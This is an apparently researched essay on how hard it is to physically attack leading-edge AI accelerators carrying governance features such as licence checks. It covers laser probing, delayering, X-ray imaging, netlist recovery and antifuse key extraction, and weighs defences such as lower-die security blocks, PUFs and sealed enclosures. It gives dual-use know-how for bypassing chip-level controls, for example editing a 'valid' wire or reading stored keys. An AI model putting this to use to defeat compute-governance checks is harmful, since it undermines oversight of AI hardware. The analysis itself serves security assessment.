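Hybrid bonding doesn't make imaging much harder, because imaging destroys the chip anyway, but a stack takes longer to image than a single die. TechInsights sells an analysis of the hybrid-bonded 7950X3D that includes its critical dimensions.

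An attacker might also remove only part of the upper die. In Electronic Device Failure Analysis, Jacobs describes how imec removes the upper wafer's silicon over a small area to find faults in the joints beneath. His samples were test chains of many joints wired in series, so he didn't have to keep a processor running. On an accelerator, the attacker would have to find an area the chip could run without, perhaps one of many identical arithmetic units. The upper die's metal would still be in the way, and some of it might carry signals or power to neighbouring circuits.

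### Finding faults in a buried die

Chip makers have the same access problem when a stacked chip fails. According to a roadmap ASM International published in 2023, stacking blocks the line of sight to the middle dies, and X-ray, magnetic and acoustic tools needed finer resolution.

Heat can cross a stack, but the signal weakens with depth. If the heat source switches on and off at a steady rate, the temperature ripple in solid silicon shrinks by roughly

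A = e^(−d/μ)

Here d is the depth and μ is the spreading distance that also limits thermography's resolution. For a source 100 µm down, about 15% of the ripple remains at 10 kHz and 83% at 100 Hz. Engineers therefore need slow switching to get a clear signal from a buried die, but slow switching gives poorer resolution. A real stack weakens the ripple further because its insulating layers conduct heat poorly.

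The same weakening helps explain why Chambers finds thermal laser stimulation less successful further down. But Jacobs notes that analysts can estimate depth from the delay in the response, which could help them identify the die a fault is in.

*EOTPR Fine pitch probing for die-to-die interconnect failure analysis* (2025) explains that faults in links between dies are hard to locate because engineers can't reach the links directly from the package substrate. The paper uses a form of reflectometry, which sends a short pulse along a wire and times the echo. This can show where a wire is broken, but not what data an intact wire carries.

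Focused X-rays are the most promising way to reach logic in a buried die. Nvidia has worked on the method with the instrument maker Sigray, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *X-Ray Device Alteration (XDA) of Flip-Chip Packaged FinFET Devices*. Chambers expects the method's micrometre resolution to hold for stacked logic.

*X‑Ray Assisted Device Alteration for 3DIC with Gate‑All‑Around Transistors* (2026), presented on 7 October, supports part of that expectation. The researchers used an X-ray beam to disturb a working base die through a realistic stack, but they had to hold the beam on each point for longer to get a comparable response. In a separate test on a gate-all-around chip with backside power, they traced a fault to particular cells in a scan chain, a line of registers that engineers use for testing. The beam was about 1.6 µm wide, but by moving it in steps as small as 0.25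 µm and tracking how the response changed, they located the fault to less than a micrometre.

The experiment shows that the beam can reach a working buried die. An attacker would still gain less from this precision than an engineer looking for faults does, because the method doesn't read stored values and the beam covers about 250 gate positions on Intel 18A. The beam also slows the transistors a little more with each dose, so repeated scans alter the circuit.

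### Reading the links between dies

Splitting a design into several dies also creates larger targets. A small transistor can drive a wire a few micrometres long, but a connection to another die on an interposer may be several millimetres long and has a microbump at each end. It therefore needs a much larger transistor, which is easier to find with a laser and gives a clearer signal.

Deric and colleagues tested this on the VU9P, an FPGA made by AMD's Xilinx business. It has three identical 16 nm dies side by side on a 65 nm interposer, with 17,280 links between each pair of neighbours. The links use microbumps, not hybrid bonds.

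The researchers exposed the backs of the dies and used a 1.3 µm laser without an immersion lens. They sent a 100 MHz signal through 32 ordinary registers and 24 link drivers, then mapped the chip's activity to compare the two. At the same magnification, the drivers appeared much larger, while the ordinary registers blurred together in pairs. The researchers also recorded waveforms, averaging 5, 25 or 100 repetitions, and the signals from the ordinary registers were noisier than those from the drivers.

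The researchers needed a couple of hours to find the right place on an unfamiliar die. After that, they could recognise columns of link drivers by eye within minutes, but not the ordinary logic. It helped that they could program the chip with patterns that served as landmarks. They think an attacker could find the links on a fixed design by looking for repeated structures and controlling the input data, but they didn't test this.

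The VU9P is a FinFET chip, so the experiment shows that academic researchers can read signals from FinFETs with a commercial microscope. They chose the signals themselves and recovered no secret.

Deric and colleagues also tested whether a chip could detect the probing. The laser slightly warms the driver, which delays its signal. They measured the delay on the probed link and subtracted the delay on a distant one to remove changes that affected the whole chip. At full laser power, the difference changed by only 0.792 ps (trillionths of a second), building up over about a second. A second type of sensor also detected the change. But ordinary activity nearby can also warm a circuit, and an attacker can use less laser power because the drivers are so easy to read. The researchers conclude that reliable detection remains an open problem.

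Their alternative is to stop an attacker from averaging repeated readings. The sending die would combine the data with fresh random bits each time and the receiving die would remove them, so the signal on the link would differ after every reset. The random bits must also cross the link, so the researchers would put delay sensors on the wires that carry them.

These results apply more directly to accelerators with side-by-side dies, such as the B100, than to hybrid-bonded stacks. A hybrid bond is so short that its driver can be much smaller. eeNews Europe's *First 3.5D face-to-face packaging for AI processors* reports that Broadcom's face-to-face links use a tenth as much power as links between side-by-side dies. That suggests a much smaller electrical load, though some of the saving may come from simpler supporting circuits.

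Attackers could keep some of their advantage because the joints are 6 to 9 µm apart, about 190 to 280 times the metal pitch on Intel 18A. If designers place each driver next to its joint, neighbouring drivers will be far enough apart for an ordinary infrared spot to separate them. Nobody appears to have published a laser-probing test of hybrid-bonded links.

### A security block in the lower die

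The maker of the licensed chip could put the checking circuit in the lower die and the arithmetic units in the upper one. Infrared light from the heat-sink side then couldn't reach the circuit, and an attacker editing it from that side would have to cut through the upper die. Removing that die would destroy the computing power the edit was meant to unlock.

The output of the check is much less secure, because the "valid" signal has to cross the bond to transistors in the upper die, which have bare silicon behind them. An attacker could edit the receiving end instead of the buried circuit. A key that crossed the bond would also be exposed to optical probing in the upper die.

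A designer could avoid sending the signal between dies by having the lower die cut off something the upper die needs. In an accelerator built like MI300, for example, the check could block data traffic within the input/output die, and editing one wire in the upper die would not restore that traffic.

A key that stays in the lower die could still be at risk, because that die receives its power from the package and may be able to start up alone. In a face-to-back stack, polishing away the upper die would expose the thinned silicon behind the lower die's transistors. If the security block loaded its key without checking that the upper die was present, an attacker might then read the key optically. This would work only if the thin die survived the polishing and the cut ends of its vias caused no short circuits.

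The block should therefore exchange messages with the upper die before it loads any secret. Deric and Holcomb have proposed using signal delays between dies to check that a system is intact, which might make a substitute die easier to detect. Neither measure would stop an attacker from disturbing the supply voltage or clock, since the supply and clock still reach the lower die through the package.

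## Imaging the whole chip to recover its design

An attacker without the maker's design files has to reconstruct the design from finished chips before cutting the "valid" wire or reading a key register. This requires imaging at least part of the die and working out the circuit from the images.

### Picture, netlist and purpose

A complete set of images shows where the metal and the transistors are, but not which shapes form a logic gate or which gate drives which. The analyst needs a netlist for that, which lists all the gates and their connections and serves as the circuit diagram. The analyst must then work out what the circuit does. In the licensed chip, the images would show a strip of copper, and the netlist would show that it runs from the output of one gate to the inputs of several hundred others. To learn that the strip carries "valid", the analyst would have to work out that the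 circuit behind that gate checks a signature.

The trading firm Jane Street published the layout of a small chip as a puzzle and asked what the chip did. Van Driel and Post, who describe their solution in *Reverse engineering an ASIC*, had a perfect layout, free of dust and blur, but could learn very little from it alone. The file also contained the names of the logic cells, which helped by identifying a 130 nm process with public documentation. Photographs of an accelerator contain no names, and the makers of leading-edge processes keep such documentation confidential.

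### Delayering with an electron microscope

Electrons don't travel far into solid material (Paul Scherrer Institute, *New X-ray world record*), so a scanning electron microscope shows only the surface, and the analyst has to remove the die layer by layer.

The surface must stay extremely flat. The lowest metal layers are only tens of nanometres thick, while a large accelerator die, at about 800 mm², is roughly 28 mm across. If one edge ends up 50 nm lower than the other, a slope equivalent to 5 cm over 28 km, the images from a single session show two different layers.

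The microscope also captures only a small area at a time, so software has to stitch the images together. *Fast, Full Chip Image Stitching of Nanoscale Integrated Circuits*, by Zhang, van der Wal and colleagues, gives a figure of 1 million images for a 1 cm² die at 4 nm per pixel. An 800 mm² die would therefore need 8 million images per layer, or about 50 trillion pixels. A multi-beam microscope recording half a billion pixels a second would take about 28 hours per layer, or a little over five weeks for 16 layers of wiring and 16 of vertical connections. The coarse upper layers need fewer pixels, but removing the layers takes extra time.

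Images of chips are harder to stitch together than images of landscapes because chips contain many repeated structures. Where two images overlap on a row of identical parallel wires, they match almost as well when the software shifts one image by the spacing between wires. The netlist then connects every wire crossing that seam to the wrong neighbour. Zhang and colleagues reduced such errors by spreading the matching points across the overlap, using polishing scratches as landmarks, and rejecting any match that was inconsistent with most of the matches around it.

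### A 10 nm chip, delayered from the back

In *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits* (2025), DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues describe removing the layers of a FinFET chip from the silicon side. They thinned the silicon mechanically, then removed the rest with a gas that stops etching at the insulating trenches between transistors. A broad ion beam then wore away the wiring, starting with the finest layer. The wavelength of the ultraviolet light that the material emits under the beam indicates which layer the beam has reached.

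An analyst who starts from the back of the chip reaches the transistors early. Before removing the last of the silicon, the researchers could use the microscope to see its doping, meaning which impurities the factory had added and where. The doping distinguishes the two types of transistor and helps to identify the power and ground wires deeper in the chip. The lowest metal layers are also very thin and uniform, which makes them quicker and easier to remove evenly. The gas destroys the fins, but the insulation around them keeps their outline.

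The features were close to the microscope's resolution limit, but it resolved individual tungsten structures in the lowest layer of a memory block, then the copper connections and the first copper layer. The images were good enough to stack on top of one another.

Automatic extraction failed at the next copper layer. The wires were intact, but their brightness varied along their length, which made extraction by conventional algorithms "difficult if not impossible". Early attempts with machine learning were more promising. In the logic areas, capacitors built up charge under the ion beam and wore away more slowly than their surroundings, leaving remnants of one layer on top of the next. The researchers plan to neutralise the charge by flooding the surface with electrons.

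The article is good evidence that an analyst can separate and resolve the finest layers of a 10 nm chip, but weaker evidence about whole chips. The researchers claim nanometre uniformity across the full die, but their stitched example covers 64 by 50 µm, 1/250,000 of the area of an 800 mm² die, and they present no finished netlist. Four of the five researchers are from Varioscale, a company that specialises in this kind of work. Much of the research came from a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency, to analyse 10 nm chips in full, so at least one government has thought the goal worth funding.

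Gate-all-around transistors are also large enough to image. Technology Networks' *High-Resolution 3D Electron Microscopy Reveals “Mouse Bite” Defects in Semiconductors* reports that Cornell University researchers working with TSMC imaged atomic-scale defects in transistors whose channels may be only 15 to 18 atoms wide. Such methods examine a few transistors at a time, so a whole die is difficult to image because it has so many.

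### X-ray ptychography

X-rays pass through a chip, so they can be used to image its layers without removing them. No X-ray lens focuses finely enough to form a sharp image of the smallest wires, so ptychography computes the image instead of forming it with a lens.

A narrow, coherent X-ray beam, in which the waves move in step, passes through a small spot on the chip. The wires scatter the waves, which reinforce each other in some directions and cancel in others, and a detector records the resulting pattern. Because the detector records only the brightness of the waves and not their relative timing, many different structures could have produced the same pattern. The operator therefore records patterns across the whole area, moving the chip by less than the width of the spot each time. Each piece of the chip contributes to several patterns, and software searches for the one structure that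 fits them all. Repeating the scan with the chip turned to many angles gives a three-dimensional image.

The best-known results come from the Swiss Light Source, a synchrotron at the Paul Scherrer Institute that produces intense X-rays by bending the path of electrons travelling at nearly the speed of light. In *The Naked Chip* (2022), Levi and Aeppli describe buying an Intel Pentium processor, a 22 nm FinFET chip, for about $50 in a local shop. The team cut out a pillar 10 µm wide and in 2017 published an image of its wiring at a resolution of about 15 nm.

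A whole die can't be imaged by rotating it like a pillar, because the X-rays penetrate only about 30 µm and would have to cross 10 mm or more of chip when the die was edge-on. The team instead used laminography, in which the chip stays tilted to the beam and turns about an axis perpendicular to its surface. The beam then always takes a short, slanting path through the chip, although the silicon still has to be thin.

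Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues, in *Chip Scan*, tried this on a 16 nm FinFET chip. A coarse scan of a 300 µm square at 500 nm resolution took 30 hours. A fine scan of a region 40 µm wide at 19 nm resolution took 60 hours. They compared part of one metal layer with the original design file and found all the connections correct. When they put a false pattern into the design file, software found the mismatch automatically.

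That layer was not a hard test, because its long wires were 576 nm apart, 18 times the 32 nm metal pitch on Intel 18A. At that pitch, wires and gaps are each about 16 nm wide, so an image with 19 nm resolution would blur them together.

### How long a whole die would take

The 60-hour scan gives a starting point for estimating the time for an 800 mm² die:

800 mm² / (0.04 mm × 0.04 mm) = 500,000 squares

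500,000 × 60 hours = 30 million hours

Scanning the whole die would take about 3,400 years. Levi and Aeppli hope for a 10,000-fold increase in X-ray flux, the number of usable photons reaching the chip each second. Holler and colleagues break this down into a factor of 100 from brighter synchrotrons, 10 from using a wider band of wavelengths and 10 from more efficient focusing. If scanning sped up by the same factor, it would take 3,000 hours, or about four months.

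The estimate of 30 million hours is optimistic in several ways. Holler and colleagues give 40 µm as the diameter of a circle, and covering the die with circles of that size would take at least 38 million hours. Their instrument can scan at most 12 by 12 mm, so a large accelerator die would have to be scanned in pieces.

The estimate also assumes that 19 nm is fine enough, but Levi and Aeppli themselves expect the finest new wiring to require a resolution below 10 nm. According to *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*, the number of photons needed to image a given volume rises with the inverse fourth power of the resolution, so halving the size of the smallest visible feature takes 16 times as many photons.

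| Resolution | Photons needed, relative to 19 nm | Time at the original flux | Time at 10,000 times the flux |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 nm | 1 | 30 million hours | 3,000 hours (4 months) |
| 10 nm | 13 | 390 million hours | 39,000 hours (4.5 years) |
| 4 nm | 509 | 15 billion hours | 1.5 million hours (170 years) |

Levi and Aeppli also say that the extra flux would allow a resolution of 2 nm in less time than 19 nm now takes. This agrees with the rule, which requires about 8,100 times as many photons for 2 nm as for 19 nm. But the finer resolution would use nearly all the extra flux, leaving too little to also make the scan thousands of times faster.

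Finally, the estimate assumes that scan time depends only on flux. By the fourth-power rule, the 500 nm scan needed so few photons that it should have taken about half a minute, but it took 30 hours. Moving the chip and recording each pattern presumably took most of that time. A brighter beam would shorten a scan 10,000-fold only if the mechanics, detector and software were fast enough.

Later work has improved resolution much more than coverage. In 2024, the Swiss team imaged part of a 7 nm chip at 4 nm resolution. They had found that the beam wobbled, so they took many short exposures at each point, used software to group those with the beam in the same position, and added them up. The sample was less than 5 µm across, and Physics Today (2024) reports that the data took 40 hours to collect. At that rate, an 800 mm² die would take at least 1.6 billion hours. Physics Today adds that a synchrotron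 upgrade could in theory cut the 40 hours to one, in which case the die would still take about 40 million hours.

Other groups have reported separate gains in speed. In *High-speed X-ray ptychographic tomography* (2022), Batey, Rau and Cipiccia scanned a cube 20 µm wide in less than three hours by moving the sample continuously. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) reports cutting the total time by a factor of up to 9.57 by reconstructing the image with a neural network. These gains may not multiply, since they come from different samples and resolutions. In *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025), Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, from the Swiss team, still consider high-resolution X-ray imaging too slow for large-scale chip inspection. They hope to speed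 it up by exploiting the regular, layered structure of the wiring.

Smaller X-ray sources are further from being able to image a whole leading-edge chip. A laboratory instrument described in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector for fast, lab-based nanoscale x-ray* (2026) took just over 10 hours to image about 1,200 µm³ of a 130 nm chip, though the researchers think two hours would have been enough. The instrument could resolve features of 160 nm.

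X-rays are more practical for a small part of the die. With the hoped-for flux, imaging 1 mm² would take less than four hours at 19 nm resolution and about 80 days at 4 nm, if flux were the limiting factor. An attacker could scan the die coarsely, find the likely security block and image only that in detail. An electron microscope is far quicker for a complete die. The main advantage of X-rays is that they leave the chip intact, which matters little to an attacker who has other copies.

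### From images to a netlist

To turn images into a netlist, software has to recognise the wires, vertical connections and transistors in each layer, then follow the connections between layers. It usually identifies gates by comparing shapes with a library of standard cells. *CRESS* (2026) notes that if the software can't recognise whole cells, the analyst has to start from single transistors and work out the gates from how the transistors connect.

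Small error rates matter because a chip has so many connections. If the software misreads one connection in a million on a chip with 100 billion, the netlist contains 100,000 errors. Some will be harmless, but one in the wrong place can make a licence check appear to accept everything.

Some cells differ in function but look almost identical. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) examined images of four cell libraries and found such pairs in all of them. The study is mainly about sabotage by swapping one cell for another, and its improved comparison method detected tiny differences. But the method compares cell images with known reference images, which an outsider studying an unfamiliar process would first have to build up.

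In *SoK*, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) reviewed 187 papers on recovering and analysing netlists. They consider fully automatic recognition unrealistic and manual correction unavoidable. Of the papers that disclose a process, most used chips made on processes between 180 nm and 28 nm, only four cover FinFET chips, and none covers gate-all-around transistors.

This public record probably understates what the best laboratories can do. Karadağ and colleagues left out work that had not been peer reviewed, which would exclude most of what intelligence agencies and commercial analysts know. They say that the equipment costs millions of dollars and that practical use is concentrated in national security and supply-chain checks. Fraunhofer's *Detecting Chip-Level IP Infringement* (2026) shows that there is also commercial demand, describing how a German public research institute analyses chip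 layouts and functions to support patent claims.

### From a netlist to an explanation

Logic synthesis, the software step that turns a designer's code into gates, discards the names and spreads each operation across many gates. A one-line addition becomes hundreds of unlabelled gates. Analysts reverse this by grouping gates that share control signals or have similar surroundings, then comparing each group with known circuits. Ciphers have a distinctive structure that helps analysts locate them. According to Karadağ and colleagues, researchers have concentrated on these early steps and hardly explored how to work out a circuit's overall purpose, which human experts still do. Nearly all published methods also assume an error-free netlist.

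Language models have begun to automate part of the work. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, 2026) divided netlists into pieces, each containing all the logic that determines the next values of a related group of registers. A separate AI agent rewrote each piece as compact, readable code. A formal checker accepted a rewrite only if it could prove mathematically that the rewrite behaved identically to the original piece, and other agents assembled the accepted pieces. The method succeeded in 17 of 21 combinations of a model and a design, compared with 6 when the model received the whole netlist. With the cheapest model, the median cost was less than a dollar.

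The largest circuit they recovered was a subset of Intel's 80386 processor with 20,794 gates, and an earlier version of the method succeeded on it in one of two runs. An accelerator has billions of transistors, but an attacker doesn't need to understand its arithmetic units. A licence check might be small enough for such methods, once someone has found it and separated it from the rest of the chip.

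The proof shows only that the code matches the netlist, so the recovered code will reproduce any error introduced by imaging. Efe and colleagues also couldn't prove that they had recovered the original design when the functions of some cells were hidden. Look-alike cells could therefore serve as a defence, but an attacker with a working chip could test guesses about the cells' functions against the chip's behaviour, which the attacker in this study could not do.

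### Metal on the back and stacked dies

No one appears to have published a netlist recovered from a chip with backside power or from a hybrid-bonded stack, so any claim about how these technologies affect imaging is an inference.

Backside metal removes one advantage of starting from the silicon side. On the 10 nm chip, the analysts reached thin, uniform layers almost at once. On a chip with backside power, they would first have to remove several micrometres of coarse copper and insulation, then stop within tens of nanometres of the right depth. Any unevenness from removing the thick layers would carry over into the thin ones.

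Backside power delivery also makes some of the analyst's work easier. The power contacts on the back show which transistor terminals connect to the supply, and the wiring on the front carries almost only signals. The front wiring can also be coarser, as it was on Intel's test chip.

X-rays can pass through a few micrometres of power wiring, but the extra metal absorbs some of them and makes the sample thicker. A thicker sample is harder to image because only a limited depth is in sharp focus, and that depth shrinks with the square of the resolution. Improving the resolution from 19 nm to 4 nm makes it about 23 times smaller. Aidukas and colleagues report a reconstruction method that extends this depth at least tenfold. The carrier would also need to be thinned.

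A stack of two dies roughly doubles the area to image, but the analyst doesn't have to preserve both dies in the same specimen. The analyst can take the upper die from one stack and the lower die from another, grinding away the other die each time. Matching the two sets of images should be easy because the joints between the dies are micrometres apart.

### One map for every copy

Imaging doesn't need a working chip, so the attacker doesn't have to supply the die with power, a clock or cooling. Without power, a sensor mesh can't raise an alarm or erase anything.

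Imaging several copies of the chip also reduces errors, though each copy is destroyed in the process. Karadağ and colleagues say that a perfect netlist requires multiple samples. Suppose, as before, that the software misreads one connection in a million, and that dust or uneven polishing causes these errors, so they fall in different places on each chip. If the analyst images three chips and accepts the majority reading, a connection is wrong only if it is misread on at least two of them. The expected number of errors among 100 billion connections falls from 100,000 to 0.3. Voting doesn't help with look-alike cells, because the software misreads them the same way every time.

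The finished map applies to every chip of the same design, because the factory prints them all from the same set of masks. The "valid" wire runs through the same place in each, so the attacker needs to find it only once. Chips of the same design differ mainly in what the maker sets after manufacture, such as identity numbers, keys and which faulty units are disabled, and reading those values is a separate task. A revision with new masks may move the wire, but if the attacker can identify the parts that changed, they would need to image only those.

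A designer could keep part of the check out of the images by building it in programmable logic, as in an FPGA. The attacker would then need the configuration data as well as the map. The designer can encrypt that data, but Karadağ and colleagues note that researchers have often broken or bypassed this encryption on FPGAs.

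## Which parts of a governance feature these structures cover

The argument's first premise is that an attacker has to work inside the die to defeat a governance feature. Small transistors, fine wiring and back metal protect only what is inside the die. In the licensed chip, the "valid" wire is inside the die, but it only carries the result of a check. That check depends on stored keys, firmware, a clock or counter, and sometimes data from other chips.

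In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide a licensing mechanism into the licence, a meter that measures use, and a throttling action that slows or stops the chip when it has no valid licence. They point out that Intel already sells something similar, Intel On Demand, which lets customers buy licences to unlock certain chip functions.

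Some parts of such a mechanism need secrecy, meaning an attacker must not be able to read them, and others need integrity, meaning an attacker must not be able to change them. Probing and imaging threaten secrecy, while circuit edits threaten integrity.

### The public key and the device key

The licensing authority's public key needs integrity but not secrecy. An attacker who replaced it with their own could sign any number of licences. But if the chip stores the key as 256 bits, a replacement will differ in about 128 of them, which would mean many edits inside the die. Fixing the "valid" wire at one value takes only one edit, so an attacker who can edit the die has little reason to change the key. The chip's identity number also needs only integrity. If an attacker could give many chips the same number, one licence would work on all of them.

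The licensed chip needs a secret device key only if it has to prove something to an outsider, such as its location. In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, servers at known places time how long the chip takes to answer a message, and the chip signs its answers with its device key. An owner who can copy that key to a second chip can keep the second chip at the approved address to answer in place of the first, and move the first elsewhere.

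An owner who wants to keep using the first chip has to read its key without destroying the chip, but other secrets may be worth losing a chip for. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, suggest encrypting AI models so that only particular accelerators can decrypt them. Anyone who read one accelerator's key could decrypt the copy of the model meant for it, and the model might be worth far more than the accelerator.

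### Why permanent storage may not shrink

A chip that has to keep its key when the power is off needs permanent storage, usually fuses or antifuses. A fuse is a conducting link that the maker breaks with a strong current. An antifuse is a pair of conductors separated by thin insulation, which the maker breaks through with a high voltage to connect them.

The high voltage makes antifuses difficult to shrink. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025), in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, put it at roughly 6 to 10.5 V, whereas leading-edge logic runs at less than 1 V. Each cell in the memory they studied combines a thin layer of insulation that is meant to break with a transistor whose insulation is thick enough to survive. The chip also needs a circuit to generate the voltage. The transistor and this circuit must be large enough to withstand the voltage,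 so they may shrink much less than the logic around them.

Antifuses exist on newer processes. *A 16Kb Antifuse One-Time-Programmable Memory in 5nm High-K Metal-Gate FinFET CMOS*, by Chou, Li and colleagues, describes one made by TSMC that still needs a special high-voltage scheme. Design & Reuse's *Optimal OTP for Advanced Node and Emerging Applications* describes a commercial design, in mass production at 7 nm and below, that eases the high-voltage problem by dividing the voltage within each cell.

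Sources disagree about how well fuses scale. Tech Design Forum's *The antifuse advantage for one-time programmable non-volatile memory* claims they scale poorly to FinFET processes and take up a lot of space. A vendor's press release carried by DIGITIMES claims its metal fuse shrinks along with the chip's wiring and could move directly to 2 nm gate-all-around chips. Neither source is neutral, and even if the vendor is right, wiring shrinks much less than process names suggest.

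### Reading antifuses at 40 nm

The insulation in a modern antifuse can be as thin as 1 nm, so an ordinary electron microscope can't show whether it has broken. Synopsys' *Scalability, Security and Reliability with One-Time Programmable Non-Volatile Memory* presents this as a security advantage of the antifuse memory the company sells. A more powerful type of electron microscope can show the break, but only in a thin slice cut from the chip. Zonenberg and colleagues estimate that reading a 256-bit key this way would cost more than half a million dollars.

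The researchers found a cheaper method that detects the electrical effect of the break instead of its shape. A focused ion beam deposits charge as it scans the surface. The charge drains through a programmed cell but not a blank one, so the two differ in brightness. They used the method on the RP2350, a Raspberry Pi microcontroller made on TSMC's 40 nm process with Synopsys antifuse memory. After preparing the specimen, they could image 4,096 cells in about an hour.

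Neighbouring cells share a contact, so the researchers' image shows only whether at least one cell in each pair has been programmed. This still reveals the whole key if the neighbouring cells are blank, which the researchers think will often be true. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* confirms the result but calls the work painstaking and expensive. The company did not fix the weakness in the next revision of the chip, but planned to advise customers on how to store secrets more safely.

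IOActive (2025), the security company where the researchers work, thinks all products using the same family of Synopsys memory on TSMC's 40 nm process are very likely to be vulnerable. Zonenberg and colleagues expect the physics to apply to many other processes, but they tested only this one. No similar result for a FinFET chip appears to be public. But the claim that the memory was too small to read has already failed once, because a break too small to see can still have an easily measurable electrical effect.

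Fuse memories are also easy to find, because they form regular blocks that stand out from the surrounding logic. TechInsights (2018) located the antifuse blocks on an 18 nm memory chip after removing its layers down to the transistor gates. Zonenberg and colleagues recommend encrypting the stored data with a circuit scattered among ordinary logic gates. An attacker would then have to find and understand that circuit too, and dense logic makes this harder. The researchers consider it even better to give each chip its own key, so that no single chip holds a very valuable secret.

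### Keys that exist only while the chip is running

An attacker can read permanent storage with the power off, so sensor meshes, back metal and stacked dies protect it as little as they protect against imaging. Stored data can also survive physical damage to the device. *World-First SEM-based Recovery of Crash EDR Data from the EEPROM* (2026) reports using an electron microscope to recover crash data from a badly damaged car safety module, though this is not evidence about leading-edge chips.

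Designers can avoid storing the key permanently by keeping it in battery-powered memory and erasing it if a sensor detects tampering. *Defense-in-Depth* warns that erased memory can retain physical traces of its contents, which an attacker may be able to read if they work quickly enough.

Another option is a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences between chips. One common type uses the pattern of 0s and 1s that memory cells settle into when the power comes on, so the key doesn't exist while the chip is off. Not every PUF has this advantage. *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Oxide-Breakdown-Based PUF* (Saraza-Canflanca, Fodor and colleagues) describes types in which a high voltage creates a conducting path in one of two identical devices, and the bit depends on which device breaks down. The path remains when the power is off, much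 as in an antifuse.

Any key is exposed when the chip uses it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that a PUF's secret passes along wires and through registers, where an attacker might read it with a needle or a laser. Published attacks have already used lasers to read the registers of a 60 nm FPGA and the key memory of a 20 nm one.

Leading-edge structures give the most protection when the attacker has to keep the chip running with its alarms active and most of its back metal in place. Attacking a memory-based PUF requires this, so a designer who replaces a fuse key with one gets much more protection from the same manufacturing process.

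### The checking logic and the throttle

The checking logic needs integrity. It consists of ordinary transistors and wires, so it benefits directly from the difficulty of editing a leading-edge chip. O'Gara and colleagues agree that smaller features, more metal layers and complex packaging can make security circuits harder for attackers to find, but add that the same complexity can also hide malicious circuits from inspectors. That is a serious drawback if rival states have to trust the same hardware.

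The number of edits an attacker needs depends on how the throttle works. If one "valid" wire controls all the arithmetic units, one edit may be enough. Petrie and Aarne suggest that spreading the feature's hardware throughout the accelerator could make it harder to disable, but also harder for outsiders to audit.

### Firmware

Firmware is the low-level software that runs on a chip. If it performs the licence check, attackers must not be able to alter it. Many processors load their firmware from a separate memory chip on the board, where the processor's geometry does not protect it. The usual protection is secure boot, in which permanent code on the die checks the firmware's signature before running it. The chip can also reject any version number below a stored minimum, which stops an attacker from reinstalling an old version with a known flaw.

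Secure boot also shows why secrecy and integrity need separate assessments. Zonenberg and colleagues read the RP2350's fuses, but this did not let them run unauthorised firmware, because the signature check doesn't depend on a secret stored in the chip. An attacker who read a decryption key from the fuses could decrypt a customer's firmware but still couldn't sign a replacement.

A smaller process doesn't correct mistakes in the code either. The contest that Zonenberg and colleagues entered also uncovered flaws in the RP2350's permanent start-up code, and Raspberry Pi had to change the chip's wiring layers to fix them. Some published attacks on secure computing work without entering the processor die. Petrie and Aarne say Nvidia doesn't claim its protected computing mode withstands sophisticated physical tampering. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues wrote in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*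 (2025) that nobody yet knew how secure such modes were on AI accelerators, because independent researchers had tested them too little.

### Clocks and counters

A licence that expires on a certain date needs a trustworthy clock. If the time comes from another chip or over a network, an attacker may be able to falsify it without opening the processor. Counting the processor's own clock cycles is safer, because slowing the clock also slows the computation the licence is supposed to limit. O'Gara and colleagues report a proposal to meter clock cycles because they are easy to track and roughly reflect the amount of work done.

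The count must survive a loss of power, or switching the chip off would reset it. If the count is in an ordinary memory chip on the board, an attacker could restore an earlier value. Antifuses on the die can't return to their blank state, but each one can record only one step. An array of 16,384 antifuses, the number in TSMC's 5 nm example, would last about 45 years at one step a day but less than two years at one step an hour.

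Fuses are therefore suitable for recording which licences a chip has used, but not for counting billions of clock cycles. A designer could record each licence's number in fuses as soon as the chip accepts the licence, and count cycles in ordinary registers. If the power failed, the chip would lose the unused part of its licence, which would inconvenience the owner but would not help an attacker.

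### Connections to memory and other chips

An accelerator exchanges data with memory stacks beside it and with other accelerators. Enforcing a rule about the size of a training run or the number of chips in a cluster depends on these connections, though a simple licence check may not. An attacker who could alter the data might make a large cluster look like many small ones. The connections between chips are much coarser than the wires within a die, so the processor's small feature size doesn't protect them.

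Encryption can protect the data in transit, at some cost in computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate this cost for Nvidia's H100 accelerator, assuming that encrypting and authenticating each byte takes about 75 operations:

share of computing power = bytes per second × 75 / operations per second

The H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second.

| Connection | Data per second | Share of computing power |
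|---|---|---|
| Memory stacks | 3,000 GB | 11% |
| Other accelerators | 900 GB | 3% |
| Wider network | 128 GB | 0.5% |

Dedicated encryption circuits might reduce this overhead, but the estimate still suggests that physically protecting the memory is better than encrypting everything sent to it.

### Protecting the package or board

Die protection comes from the chip's structure, works without power and doesn't react to an attack. Package or board protection usually relies on an enclosure that detects entry and responds, for example by erasing keys. An enclosure can cover the firmware memory, the clock and the connections, which are left exposed by die protection.

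Petrie and colleagues describe a proposal called the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, in which each AI chip would share such a sealed enclosure with its memory and a "guarantee processor", a small computer that monitors the chip's data and can enforce rules. Tampering would erase the secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. An enclosure that only showed evidence of tampering could be enough to verify past use if inspectors had access to it. Guarantees about future use require a response that disables the chip before an attacker can bypass the rules.

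Petrie and Aarne consider putting the guarantee processor not on the accelerator die but in the network interface controller, a separate chip that connects the accelerator to the wider network. The accelerator could then be made on the newest process while the chip enforcing the rules was made on an older one. An assessor would have to ask which process the maker used for the guarantee processor.

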